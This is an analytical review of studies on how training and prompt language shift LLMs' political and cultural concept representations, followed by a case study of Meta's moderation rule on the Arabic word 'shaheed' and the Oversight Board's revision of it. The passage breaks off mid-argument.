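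Chinese brides traditionally wear red, and American brides wear white. A model trained on both Chinese and English might therefore connect the English phrase "wedding dress" more closely with red than a model trained only on English. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) looked for such effects by training 40 small models with the same design, vocabulary and training procedure. They trained some only on English and the others on English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

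Two models trained separately use unrelated coordinate systems, much as two surveyors could map the same town with north pointing in different directions. Before comparing a pair of models, the researchers therefore rotated one model's coordinates to fit the other's. They chose the rotation (or reflection) W that minimises

|XW − Y|²

where X and Y hold the two models' representations of 3,000 common English words. A rotation leaves all distances and angles within a model unchanged, so it can't remove a real difference in how the model relates its concepts.

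They then compared the models on 1,000 other English concepts and 50 contrasts, each between two words such as "red" and "white". The line from one word's representation to the other's defines a direction, and every concept has a position along it. If "wedding dress" is at 1.2 in one model and 2.0 in the other, its positions differ by 0.8. The final measure averages these differences.

Even two English-only models differ, because training starts from random numbers. The researchers measured this variation and subtracted it. A bilingual model can't match an English-only model in both the amount of English and the total amount of training, so they matched one at a time, using either the same English documents for both models or different ones.

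| What the models had in common | English documents | Average disagreement between English-only models | Median extra disagreement with a bilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | same | 2.26 | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | different | 2.26 | 0.18 |
| Total training | same | 3.20 | 0.53 |
| Total training | different | 3.20 | 0.32 |

The extra disagreement was above zero in all 32 comparisons, four for each added language, so learning another language can change how a model represents concepts in English. This is much better causal evidence than a comparison of finished commercial models, because the researchers decided which models received a second language.

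The effect is modest, adding 7% to 17% to the disagreement that chance alone produces. On another measure, which compares each concept's 25 nearest neighbours, two English-only models differed on 77% of the neighbours on average, and a bilingual and an English-only model differed on 79%. The estimate of chance disagreement comes from only three pairs of English-only models. The two models in each pair had the same amount of English training and the same amount of training overall, which was never true of the bilingual comparisons. Comparing English-only models trained for different lengths of time would show how much of the extra disagreement comes from that mismatch.

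The models' token embeddings hardly differed, but the activations computed from them did, with the largest differences on average in the middle layers. Two models with similar token embeddings can therefore still relate the concepts differently in the layers that follow.

### How much of this is political

Five of the 50 contrasts concern government and law: democracy versus monarchy, federal versus centralized, customary versus codified, authority versus deliberation, and patronage versus meritocracy. Several others, such as hierarchy versus equality, also relate to politics. The concepts are grouped into ten categories, including governance and law, food, festivals and clothing. Some of the political items are odd phrases, such as "public democracy" and "public ministry".

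The training text was also a poor source of political knowledge. It consisted largely of conversations with children, children's books, news and encyclopedia articles for children, and film subtitles. A model probably could not learn from this text what a constitutional court does, though it could learn simpler facts, such as that kings live in palaces.

The most important check used 100 common physical words, including names of body parts. Their extra disagreement was 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the main concepts. Mukherjee and colleagues accept that the change in representation they found is general rather than specifically cultural. Vocabulary may explain part of the change. Ukrainian *ruka*, for example, covers both "hand" and "arm", so a model that learns Ukrainian may bring the two English words closer together without learning anything about Ukrainian culture. The experiment didn't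 examine what the models write, so nobody knows whether a user would notice the difference.

### Finding a model's neutral point

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) varied the language of the prompt without changing the models. They tested 11 models from nine developers in 16 languages on 14 topics, including democracy, immigration and public transport. They call each combination of model, language and topic a cell, for a total of 2,464 cells.

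The Political Compass, whose scores also shift with language, applies one fixed scale everywhere. Amayuelas and colleagues instead use the model's own arguments as the ends of the scale. For each cell, they

1. ask the model for ten texts in favour of something, ten against it and ten neutral ones, all with prompts in the same language;
2. turn every text into an embedding;
3. train a probe to tell the texts in favour from the texts against, so that it gives a probability p that a text is in favour;
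4. apply the probe to the neutral texts and convert each probability to a score, s = 2p − 1, which runs from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour);
5. average the scores to get the cell's neutral point.

A typical prompt for a supportive text is "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies." The neutral version replaces "supporting" with a word like "regarding". The invented example below has three neutral texts in each of two languages.

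| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Neutral point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A, probability | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 | |
| Language A, score | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Language B, probability | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.30 | |
| Language B, score | −0.30 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.20 |

The model's neutral texts resemble its own case in favour slightly more in language A, and its own case against slightly more in language B. The real study repeats this with three embedding models, standardises the scores and averages them. To compare languages, it then subtracts the topic's average across languages. A published score of 0.5 therefore means that the model's neutral texts in that language are about half a standard deviation more favourable than the average across languages on that topic.

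### Language, model and wording

Amayuelas and colleagues split the variation in the scores by source. They call variation between cells systematic because it comes from the language, topic or model.

| Source | Share of total variance, % | Share of systematic variance, % |
|---|---|---|
| Differences within a cell | 88.0 | |
| Language, alone and combined with topic | 7.4 | 62 |
| Topic | 3.1 | 26 |
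| Model, alone and in any combination | 1.4 | 12 |

Language accounts for about five times as much systematic variance as the choice of model. Most of language's share comes from effects that differ by topic. No language leans the same way on every topic, so a developer couldn't correct the scores by adding a fixed amount for each language. The pattern is similar across models. The average scores of ten models correlated at 0.61 with the scores of the eleventh, and Amayuelas and colleagues estimate that the correlation would be about 0.9 without sampling noise.

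Systematic variance is only 12% of the total. The other 88% is variation among the ten neutral texts within each cell, which share a model, language and topic but come from differently worded prompts. Removing randomness from the models' output hardly reduced this variation, so most of it comes from the wording. Someone who compares one Arabic answer with one Japanese answer will therefore learn very little about either language.

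### Democracy in Arabic and Japanese

The widest gap in the study is on democracy, where Arabic scored 0.71 and Japanese −0.96.

| Arabic | English | German | Chinese | Russian | French | Thai | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.25 | −0.31 | −0.96 |

Political culture does not obviously explain why English is closer to Arabic than to German on these scores, or why Japanese, the language of a long-established democracy, is so far below Chinese. Because an explanation could be invented for each language after the fact, a formal test is more useful. Amayuelas and colleagues compared the scores with answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. They found no significant relationship for any of the 11 topics they could match to survey questions. They also checked whether the languages fell into the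 "civilizations" proposed by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, and the match was no better than chance. The most similar pair of languages was Spanish and Russian.

These tests cover only 16 languages, so they could miss a weak relationship, but they are evidence against the idea that the shifts mainly follow the values of each language's speakers.

A negative score means only that the Japanese texts, compared with those in the other languages, are closer to the model's own Japanese case against democracy, not that they oppose it. People who rated samples of neutral texts on all the topics judged fewer than one in ten to be opposed to the position. They rated texts in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian, so nobody checked the languages at either end of the democracy scale. Their ratings of single texts also correlated only loosely with the probe's, at 0.31 to 0.37, compared with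 0.64 between two human raters.

The scores may partly reflect the translations. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the phrases that make up the prompts once, and all 11 models received the same translations. If the Japanese phrase for "democratic governance" has an unusual tone, it will affect every model's scores, and the agreement between models will look like an effect of Japanese. An automatic audit found most of the phrases equivalent to the English, but it flagged a possible reversal of meaning in 29 of the 225 words expressing support or opposition, such as "supporting" and "against". Human reviewers hadn't finished checking these.

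Amayuelas and colleagues tried to limit this problem by measuring what happens when a prompt uses a different word from the same set, such as "regarding" instead of "about". This moved the neutral point by 0.163, while changing the language moved it by 0.284. They argue that a new translation would have to make much more difference than a synonym to explain the language effect. That may not be a high bar, because a new translation would change several parts of the prompt at once. If three parts each had an independent effect as large as the synonym's, the combined effect would be

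√3 × 0.163 = 0.282

which is almost exactly the effect of language. Other parts of the prompt may matter less than this, but only a second, independent set of translations would settle it.

### Five Western languages with few differences

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They asked models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, which help people find the party closest to their views. They first tested 15 models and kept the six whose answers were reasonably stable when the wording changed.

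The models showed no significant overall difference between English and the other four languages. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Differences between models were much more common than differences between languages. The models therefore weren't reproducing the political differences that opinion surveys find between European countries.

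A model that gives similar answers in different languages may have one set of opinions for all of them, or separate opinions that happen to agree. To find out which, Weeber and colleagues trained two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5, to agree with left-wing or right-wing sentences from English-language party manifestos. The answers shifted in all five languages by nearly the same amount. If each language had its own opinions, only the English answers should have shifted. In a smaller test that used written summaries instead of yes-or-no answers, the left-trained models were also furthest left and the right-trained models least left.

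This experiment is good evidence that a model's opinions carry over between these languages, but weaker evidence about its concepts. A model can learn to agree with whatever sounds left-wing in any language while having the wrong idea of what counts as left-wing in Italy. The training sentences also came from parties in English-speaking countries, so if anything the experiment shows how easily one country's version of left and right could spread to other languages.

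### Why the studies disagree

The distance between languages can't explain most of the disagreement. Weeber and colleagues studied five related Western languages with plenty of training text, and they expect that Arabic or Chinese might behave differently. But four of their languages, English, French, German and Spanish, also appear in *Clash of Languages*, where the published scores vary almost as much among those four (a typical standard deviation of 0.26) as among all 16 languages (0.27). On immigration, the scores for English and French are the furthest apart.

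The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. A statement from a voting-advice website describes a definite policy, and the model can only answer "agree" or "disagree". A request for a neutral report on "security measures" leaves the content open, so a small change in wording can have a large effect. Weeber and colleagues also removed the models most sensitive to wording, while Amayuelas and colleagues kept all of theirs.

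The two studies also measure different things. The example below uses an imaginary scale from 0 to 10 for how favourable a model's texts are. For simplicity, it calculates the neutral point as the distance from the midpoint between the two cases, divided by half the distance between those cases.

| | Case against | Neutral texts | Case in favour | Neutral point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A in language 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
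| Model B in language 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Model A in language 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | −0.5 |

Model B is more favourable than model A throughout, but their neutral points are the same. A questionnaire would probably detect the difference in favourability. Amayuelas and colleagues' finding that the choice of model accounts for only 12% of systematic variance therefore doesn't show that models have similar politics. Weeber and colleagues found many differences between models because their questionnaire doesn't cancel those differences out.

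Model A shows the reverse problem. Its neutral texts are equally favourable in both languages, and only its case against is milder in language 2, but this still moves the neutral point. This could easily happen in practice, because models add more caveats when they argue against something. In Amayuelas and colleagues' data, they did so in every language, by different amounts. It probably isn't what happened in Japanese, which had one of the smallest differences in caveats, although that figure averages over all 14 topics.

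Both findings could be correct, because a model can agree with the same policies in French and English even if its neutral essays resemble its arguments in favour more closely in French than in English. To check this, researchers would have to give the same current models both tasks in the same languages.

### What languages share inside a model

Research on models' internals helps explain why opinions carry over between languages. Researchers look for *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as smallness or the French language. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and for opposites became active each time. The model then converted the result into the language of the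 question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

Sharing doesn't require English to dominate the training text. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. For each feature, they calculated the share pₗ of its activity that occurred in each language l, and then a score based on entropy:

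H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ / log 5

A feature active equally often in all five languages scores 1, one active in two of them scores 0.43, and one active only in Arabic scores 0. In the 12-layer models, features in the middle layers had the highest scores, and those in the early and late layers were more specific to one language. A model trained without any English showed the same pattern.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found the largest differences between bilingual and English-only models in the middle layers. These results fit together, because if English and Chinese use some of the same features, training on Chinese text can change what those features do when the model reads English. However, neither experiment tested this link.

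In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) show that models use representations shared across languages to produce words. For example, they record a model's internal numbers as it translates "mill" from Spanish into English and from Polish into Russian, then average those numbers. When the model is about to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, they replace its numbers with this average. If the model then writes *moulin*, the French for "mill", the average must have carried the concept without tying it to Spanish, English, Polish or Russian. In EuroLLM, a small model for mainly European languages, the replacement often worked from early in training, and worked best when the output was in English, the language with the most training text.

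Averaging a word's representations over many languages removed a meaning that the other languages don't share. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and the model translated it into English as "avocado" before the intervention and as "attorney" afterwards. By analogy, averaging *demokaraasi* with "democracy", *Demokratie* and *democracia* would probably keep the sense of elections and lose the sense of neighbours helping each other lift a roof. But the researchers imposed this averaging, and a model may keep the local sense without it. The test also covered only single nouns that had a translation in every language.

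Other work shows that much remains specific to a language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) finds language-specific features and reports that activating them can change the language a model writes in. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) finds that three models represent Germanic and Romance languages in largely separate directions, which overlap more for similar languages. Studies disagree about where language-specific features are. Most place them in the first and last layers, but *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reports that they occur throughout the model.

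*Language over Content* (2025) traced the internal paths that models use to answer questions about different countries. The paths overlapped more for questions about different cultures in similar languages than for questions about one culture in different languages. When a prompt changes from English to Korean, the change in a model's internal activity may therefore come more from processing the Korean language than from representing Korean culture.

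A model can represent a cultural difference and still fail to express it. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on mythology and found that they suppress knowledge at the output that a probe can detect earlier in the model. The paper contrasts this with research in which the representations themselves entangled less-documented cultures with dominant ones, and notes that both problems can occur in one model. Training on more local text might help if a model has merged two concepts, but if it already distinguishes them, the remedy would be to get that distinction into its output.

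### Why a changed answer isn't cultural adaptation

A model that answers differently in Arabic has not necessarily adapted to Arab political culture. Answers also change because of translated wording, differences in how much a model hedges, text that a government has selected, or assumptions about the user's country. In *Clash of Languages*, the neutral point moved on every topic, including public transport and renewable energy. If answers nearly always change, a change is weak evidence of cultural adaptation.

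An invented calculation shows how little. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has adapted to a culture. If it has, there is a 95% chance that its answers differ between languages, and if it hasn't, the chance is still 80%. After finding a difference, the probability that the model has adapted is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.23

The probability that the model has adapted has risen only from 20% to 23%. A more specific prediction would be a better test. Suppose researchers predict from local interviews that the Wolof answers will emphasise consensus, and that the chance of this is 80% if the model has adapted and 30% if it hasn't. If the prediction comes true, the probability that the model has adapted rises from 20% to 40%. It would rise further if a second translation gave the same result, and if the model also emphasised consensus when asked in English about Senegalese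 villagers.

The two main studies of prompts disagree about whether differences between languages are desirable. Amayuelas and colleagues treat consistency across languages as a goal for training, although they accept that some variation is legitimate. Weeber and colleagues see too little variation as a sign that models don't represent the differences between societies. Neither standard works for political concepts in general, because training for consistency could remove a correct local meaning, and training for variation could reward a model for giving Japanese speakers an arbitrary view of democracy.

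Adaptation doesn't require the answer to change with the language. A model that explains the German president's powers correctly in German should explain them the same way in English. If it mentions a veto only in English, the difference is evidence of a mistake.

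## Meta's rule on the Arabic word "shaheed"

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had a moderation rule that treated the Arabic word *shaheed* as the English word "martyr", and "martyr" as praise. The rule stated this equivalence explicitly, whereas researchers usually have to infer from a model's answers which concepts it treats as the same. Staff at Meta wrote the rule, so it isn't evidence of what language models represent. But Meta enforced it partly with automated systems, and the case shows how assuming that two words are equivalent can affect moderation across a social network.

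### What the word means

*Shaheed* is usually translated as "martyr". It is related to the Arabic for bearing witness, and "martyr" comes from the Greek for "witness", but the two words are used differently. The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* found that people use *shaheed* for those who die serving their country or a cause, while performing a religious duty, or as victims of violence or natural disaster. It is also a first name and a surname. After a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, New Zealand's government referred to the victims as *shuhada*, the plural of *shaheed*.

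People also use the word to honour those who died while killing others, but even then it doesn't always express approval. In its request for the Board's advice, Meta (2023) noted that reporters in Pakistan, where the word is a loan from Arabic, apply it to members of violent groups whose ideology they don't share. In some places, custom requires people to use it when they mention the dead. "Martyr" is therefore only a partial equivalent of *shaheed*.

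### How the rule worked

Meta keeps a secret list of dangerous organisations and individuals. It includes everyone on certain US government lists of terrorists and drug traffickers, as well as hate groups and people who carried out mass attacks. Until December 2023, Meta's policy banned praise of anyone in the list's top tier. The policy gave "Timothy McVeigh is a martyr" as an example of praise. McVeigh bombed a government building in Oklahoma City in 1995. The Arabic version of the policy translated "martyr" as *shaheed*.

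Users could normally report on listed people, discuss them neutrally or condemn them, but these exceptions didn't apply to posts that called them *shaheed*. A newspaper could quote a mourner who used the word, but not use it in its own voice. Violations brought severe penalties, and Facebook pages, which many news outlets use, reached the limits sooner than personal accounts.

In its request to the Board, Meta acknowledged that English has no direct equivalent of *shaheed* and that the rule probably removed many posts that praised nobody. It had deliberately treated the word as meaning "martyr" because a rule that ignores context is easier to apply to a huge number of posts. A language model may instead merge two concepts because its training text doesn't distinguish them.

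An Arabic classifier checked content first. Meta trains such classifiers on its reviewers' decisions, and the reviewers had to follow the rule. A classifier that reproduced their decisions perfectly would therefore have removed a government press release announcing the death of a person it called "the *shaheed*". An accuracy test based on the same decisions would have counted the removal as correct.

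Meta estimated that *shaheed* accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. This estimate came from the impressions of its policy experts and reviewers, not from a statistical analysis. Meta also analysed posts reviewed between November 2021 and January 2022, and found that removals for the word were the largest single category under its policy on dangerous individuals. The Oversight Board later stated that millions of users had lost posts unfairly, but gave no source for the number.

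### From internal review to new rule

In spring 2020, Meta began to reconsider the rule. It consulted 44 outside experts and organisations, including linguists, scholars of Islam, counterterrorism specialists and affected groups. They told Meta the word's meaning depends on who uses it and about whom. Meta also found no concrete data linking such posts to violence. It drew up two alternatives, but the people involved couldn't agree on either, so the rule stayed.

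In February 2023, Meta took the question to the Oversight Board, a body that it funds through a trust to review its moderation. It offered three options:

1. Keep the rule.
2. Allow the word if the post clearly reports on, condemns or neutrally discusses the person, and contains no other praise and no signal of violence.
3. Allow the word unless the post contains other praise or a signal of violence.

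The second option requires a moderator to find an acceptable purpose before allowing the word, while the third requires finding something objectionable besides the word. Meta expected the third option to be easier to apply because reviewers and programs would no longer have to assess *shaheed*. The third option also avoids the translation problem because it doesn't treat the word as evidence of praise.

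The Board had almost finished its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza. The Board delayed publication and commissioned a study of how people were using "shaheed". Of more than 12,000 public posts, only two supported Hamas, and nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties. This sample has the same weakness as text published under censorship, because it leaves out whatever Meta had already removed. Meta, which can see removed posts, told the Board that use of the word had not changed during the crisis, but that doesn't show how often people had used it as praise before the crisis.

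In March 2024, the Oversight Board recommended a version of the third option. Meta had proposed six signals of violence, and the Board kept three:

- a picture of a weapon;
- a statement that someone intends to use or carry a weapon, or should do so;
- a reference to an attack that Meta has put on its list.

The Board rejected military language and references to arson, looting or the destruction of property as signals because they were too broad. It left out calls for violence because another policy already bans them. Meta had also proposed counting references to any known violent incident, but the Board limited this to listed attacks. The Board wanted the usual exceptions to apply even when a post contains a signal, because newspapers often illustrate a report of a militant's death with a picture of him holding a gun.

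A minority of the Board disagreed. Some thought the ban was justified because terrorist groups use the word to glorify killers and attract recruits. Others wanted to err on the side of safety because nobody had good data on either the harm or the mistaken removals.

The Board also warned against automatically applying its conclusions to the usual English translation, "martyr", whose meaning varies less. A rule that suits *shaheed* could be too lenient for "martyr".

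Meta tested the three signals on real posts from the countries where the word appears most. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), they caught the most harmful posts without restricting too much speech, and in July 2024 Meta accepted the recommendation in full. By October it had changed its instructions to reviewers, but in its report on the second half of 2025, it was still "finalizing" the public version. The public policy, Meta's *Dangerous organisations and individuals*, mentions neither *shaheed* nor the three signals, so users can't learn the current rule on the word from it.

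### Three posts under both rules

Suppose Meta's list includes both Samir, a dead commander of an armed group, and a market bombing he organised. The table shows how the two rules apply to three invented posts.

| Post | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper writes, "The *shaheed* Samir was buried today", beside a photo of him with a rifle | Remove | Keep, as news |
| A woman writes that her brother, who died in the bombing, is a *shaheed*, and curses Samir | Keep | Keep |
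| A user writes, "The *shaheed* Samir was right to bomb the market" | Remove | Remove |

The old rule required Meta to remove the newspaper's report solely because it contained the word "shaheed". Under the new rule, the rifle counts as a signal of violence, so the report stays up only if the moderator recognises it as news.

Neither rule bans the woman's post, because her brother isn't on the list. But a hurried moderator, or a program that looks for *shaheed* near a listed name, could easily remove it. The Board gives a similar case as an example of the mistakes the old rule encouraged. The new rule doesn't fully protect her either. If a program wrongly connects the word with Samir, it will also find a reference to a listed attack, and her post will then stay up only if the program detects that she condemns him.

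The last post would break both rules even if it said "commander" instead of *shaheed*, because it justifies a listed person's violence. Meta calls this "glorification" and still bans it.

The case is harder if Samir's mother posts an ordinary portrait with the words, "My son, the *shaheed*, God have mercy on him." The old rule required Meta to remove this. Under the new one, the word is no longer a reason to remove the post, which contains no signal of violence. But Meta may still remove "positive references" to listed people if the user's intention is unclear, so the outcome depends on whether a moderator reads the post as grief or approval. A moderator would have to make the same judgment about a stranger's post that reads "Samir, *shaheed* and hero."

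### Does the new rule let praise through?

CyberWell, an organisation that monitors antisemitism on social media, worries about posts like the stranger's. In *Shaheed* (2024), it accepts that the word has legitimate uses but argues that the Board removed a safeguard at a dangerous time. The Board had relied on Meta's other rules to catch glorification, but CyberWell replies that Meta doesn't enforce those rules well enough. Even under the old rule, CyberWell had found posts that honoured the Hamas commanders Ahmed al-Ghandour and Saleh al-Arouri, and a group with 3,500 followers that commemorated Hezbollah fighters.

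The Board had considered this kind of objection. It accepted that some people use the word to endorse killers, and that many such posts together might make terrorism seem normal. But it judged that the definite harm of removing so much legitimate speech outweighed this possible harm, especially as the bans on glorification, support for terrorist groups and incitement would remain. It also found no research showing that the word causes violence, although individual cases connect a wish for martyrdom with violent acts. Meta's request mentions a man convicted in Denmark of plotting an attack, who had told a relative that he wanted to "die as a Shaheed". But he was describing his own plans, and the rule was about what people call others.

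CyberWell's data can't show how common praise is. It examined 300 Facebook posts that contained the word and that its software had already flagged as probably antisemitic, so we would expect a high share to be objectionable. Its examples also show that Meta often failed to remove posts that the old rule was meant to catch. Still, CyberWell's concern about enforcement is reasonable. A word next to a name is easier to spot than a justification of violence, so Meta may now miss more of the posts it means to ban.

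### What changed afterwards

Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (August 2025) reported that the number of daily posts containing *shaheed* with more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5% across Facebook and Instagram after the change. The figure comes from the Oversight Board's data team, which compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, using 31,498 posts, according to the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). If both periods covered full months, the number rose from about 72 posts a day to about 86.

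The increase is in the direction we would expect if the new rule worked, but it doesn't measure how many posts the old rule would have removed. It includes posts about people who were never on Meta's list, and it doesn't separate news and mourning from praise. People would also have written more about the dead in the later period under any rule, because that period included the killing of the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar and the funeral of the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah.

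Comparing *shaheed* with a word that Meta never restricted would help. Suppose posts with the ordinary Arabic word for "killed" had risen by 12% over the same months. The change in the rule would then explain an increase of only about

1.195 / 1.12 − 1 = 0.067

or 7%. The published figures include no such comparison.

Data on mistakes would be even more useful. The Board asked Meta to publish its classifiers' precision and recall in a form that allows comparison between languages. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and *recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier flags. Meta replied that it now measures accuracy for each type of violation within the policy, not only for the policy as a whole, but doesn't intend to share the results. SMEX, a digital rights group in Lebanon, criticised Meta for also not disclosing how certain a classifier must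 be before it removes a post automatically.

Meta has also tried to improve human review. Since November 2024, a system has detected the dialect of Arabic posts and sent them to the moderators most likely to understand it. In a December 2025 update, Meta (2025) wrote that it expects fewer errors as a result, but it gave no figures.

### Language models as moderators

None of these documents reports how well large language models moderate posts like these, so they don't show whether such models would make fewer mistakes than Meta's classifiers. They might, because a capable model can read a whole post and work out that the woman is calling her brother, not Samir, a *shaheed*.

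A language model could also go back to treating *shaheed* as equivalent to "martyr". Suppose a developer gives it a policy in English that bans calling listed people martyrs. If the model does this, it will remove the newspaper's report, although nobody wrote a rule about the Arabic word. Other religious and political terms carry a similar risk. *Mujahid* is usually translated as "holy warrior", and a classifier could misread *shura* in an argument about a president's powers.

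Researchers could test for this by giving a model the report of Samir's burial twice, once with *shaheed* and once with "the late", leaving everything else the same. If the model removes only the version with *shaheed*, the word alone caused the removal. They could then add or remove the rifle, translate the policy into Arabic, and repeat the test in Urdu.

Even a model that passed most of these tests could remove many legitimate posts. Let p be the share of posts with the word that really break the rules, r the model's recall and f the share of acceptable posts that it flags by mistake. Its precision is then

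pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The table assumes that the model catches 95% of the bad posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| Share of posts that break the rules | Flagged posts that really break them |
|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 2 in 12,000 | 0.3% |

The last row uses the proportion of posts supporting Hamas in the Board's sample. The true proportion is probably higher, because Meta had already removed some posts. Only Meta has the data to calculate it, so outsiders can't tell whether the model would moderate reasonably or remove mostly news and expressions of mourning.

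## Proposals for writing concept mappings down and testing them

Meta put its rule on *shaheed* in writing, so critics could object to it. Two proposals from 2026 try to make language models' assumptions about political concepts just as explicit. One gives a model a written network of values to consult when it answers a question. The other describes how experts could test whether a model relates political concepts correctly.

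### A written network of values

Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Culturally Aligned LLMs through Ontology-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning*, present OG-MAR, a system that predicts how a particular person would answer a survey question. It draws on the answers that 94,728 people in 64 countries gave to the World Values Survey. In computer science, an *ontology* is a formal list of categories and the relations between them. The researchers built one for values in four steps:

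1. They took the survey's 12 themes, such as religious values and political culture, and divided them into 64 narrower categories, such as "Institutional Confidence".
2. They wrote *competency questions*, which are questions that the finished ontology should be able to answer. One asks how economic values influence views of political regimes.
3. They gave a language model one competency question at a time, together with one respondent's answers, and had it propose relations such as "Corruption In Institutions dampens Political Interest".
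4. Two groups, with two social scientists and five students between them, reviewed the proposals separately and kept the 150 relations on which both could agree.

To predict a person's answer, OG-MAR retrieves the relations relevant to the question and five survey respondents with similar backgrounds. A language model, having summarised each respondent's values beforehand, answers as each of the five, giving reasons. The model is then prompted to choose between these answers, mainly on the strength of the reasons, and to use the number of votes to break ties.

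Seo and colleagues tested OG-MAR with four models on 2,000 cases from six other surveys, which cover Europe, the United States, China, India, Latin America and Africa. They compared it with five simpler methods: asking the question directly, assigning the model a cultural role, taking a majority vote over several answers, letting copies of the model debate, and ValuesRAG, an earlier system that also retrieves similar respondents' values but has no written relations. They also ran a version of OG-MAR that gave the model the same information without having it play the respondents.

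| Correct answers, % | ValuesRAG | OG-MAR without personas | OG-MAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6 | 59.9 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 57.3 | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 53.4 | 53.1 | 57.1 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 63.2 |

OG-MAR had the best average with all four models, but it processed more text than any other method. It beat direct questioning by 7 points with Gemini and Qwen and by 16 with EXAONE. However, the researchers turned most questions into a choice between two answers, so random guessing would get roughly half of those right. Predicting that each person gives the most common answer in their country could well be a stronger competitor than the five simpler methods, none of which does this.

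The written relations also seem to have contributed little. The system with the relations but without the personas scored an average of 0.7 points higher than ValuesRAG, and adding the personas raised the score by another 3.5. The comparison with ValuesRAG is rough because the two systems differ in other ways too. The ablation studies, which remove or change one part of the system at a time, vary the number of respondents and replace or drop the personas. None of them drops only the relations, so they don't measure how much the ontology contributes.

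### One list of categories for every country

OG-MAR's relations describe how one value affects another. They aren't concept mappings, because they don't compare concepts between countries. They also aren't tied to particular countries, so if corruption reduces political interest in one country and leads to protests in another, the system still retrieves the same relation for both. The respondents' profiles may correct the error, or the model may rely on the relation anyway.

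The categories raise the same difficulty. "Ideological Self-placement" covers both a South Korean who understands left and right mainly in terms of North Korea and an American who understands them mainly in terms of taxes. The World Values Survey also asks which features are essential to democracy, including free elections, civil rights and taxing the rich to help the poor. The answers could separate something like electoral democracy from fair shares, but OG-MAR has a single category for them, "Democratic Characteristics Importance", which is high on Sartori's ladder. A summary of one respondent's values can still mention which features that person chose, but any relation that starts from the category applies equally to someone who wants elections and someone who wants redistribution.

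Seo and colleagues' tests couldn't reveal this problem because their study excluded questions that require knowledge of a particular country or its institutions, such as how democratic respondents consider their own country and how much they trust the Electoral Commission of Ghana. That is a sensible choice for a study of general values, but it means we can learn almost nothing from the gains in the table about political concepts that differ between countries.

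Some evidence suggests that the list fits other surveys less well than its own. Seo and colleagues trained a program to assign questions to the 12 themes. It chose the right theme for 96% of held-out questions from the World Values Survey, but for only 54% of questions from the Indian survey and 34% from the Chinese one. Unfamiliar wording could explain part of the drop.

Like V-Dem's fixed questions, a shared list still has the advantage that anyone can read it and object to an entry. A researcher who thinks that corruption raises political interest in Tunisia can delete the conflicting entry or restrict it to other countries, which nobody can do with an assumption hidden in a model's weights.

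### Training a model on survey answers

OG-MAR leaves the underlying model unchanged, but a more common approach is to train the model further on survey answers from the target country. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (EMNLP 2025) found in *From Surveys to Narratives* that this training can blur the cultural differences it is meant to capture. They used the World Values Survey to train ten versions of each of three models, one per culture, and tested every version on recognising offensive posts from all ten cultures. If the training had captured the differences, each version should have done best on posts from its own culture, such as the Korean version on Korean posts.

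Their measure, C-DIST, uses the score Mᵢⱼ that the version for culture i gets on posts from culture j. It compares each version's score on its own culture with the best score that any version gets there, and averages over the n cultures:

C-DIST = (1/n) Σᵢ Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ

Training on the survey alone gave Llama 3.1 a C-DIST of 0.76, meaning that, on average, the version trained for a culture did 76% as well on that culture's posts as the best of the ten versions. Adding NormAd, a collection of everyday situations with local rules of conduct, raised the model's C-DIST to 0.89. The other two models improved only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.83 and from 0.92 to 0.94. Adding Wikipedia articles as well lowered all three models to their survey-only scores or below.

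Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that training on survey data alone tends to homogenize cultures. A hypothetical example with two cultures shows that C-DIST can't establish this.

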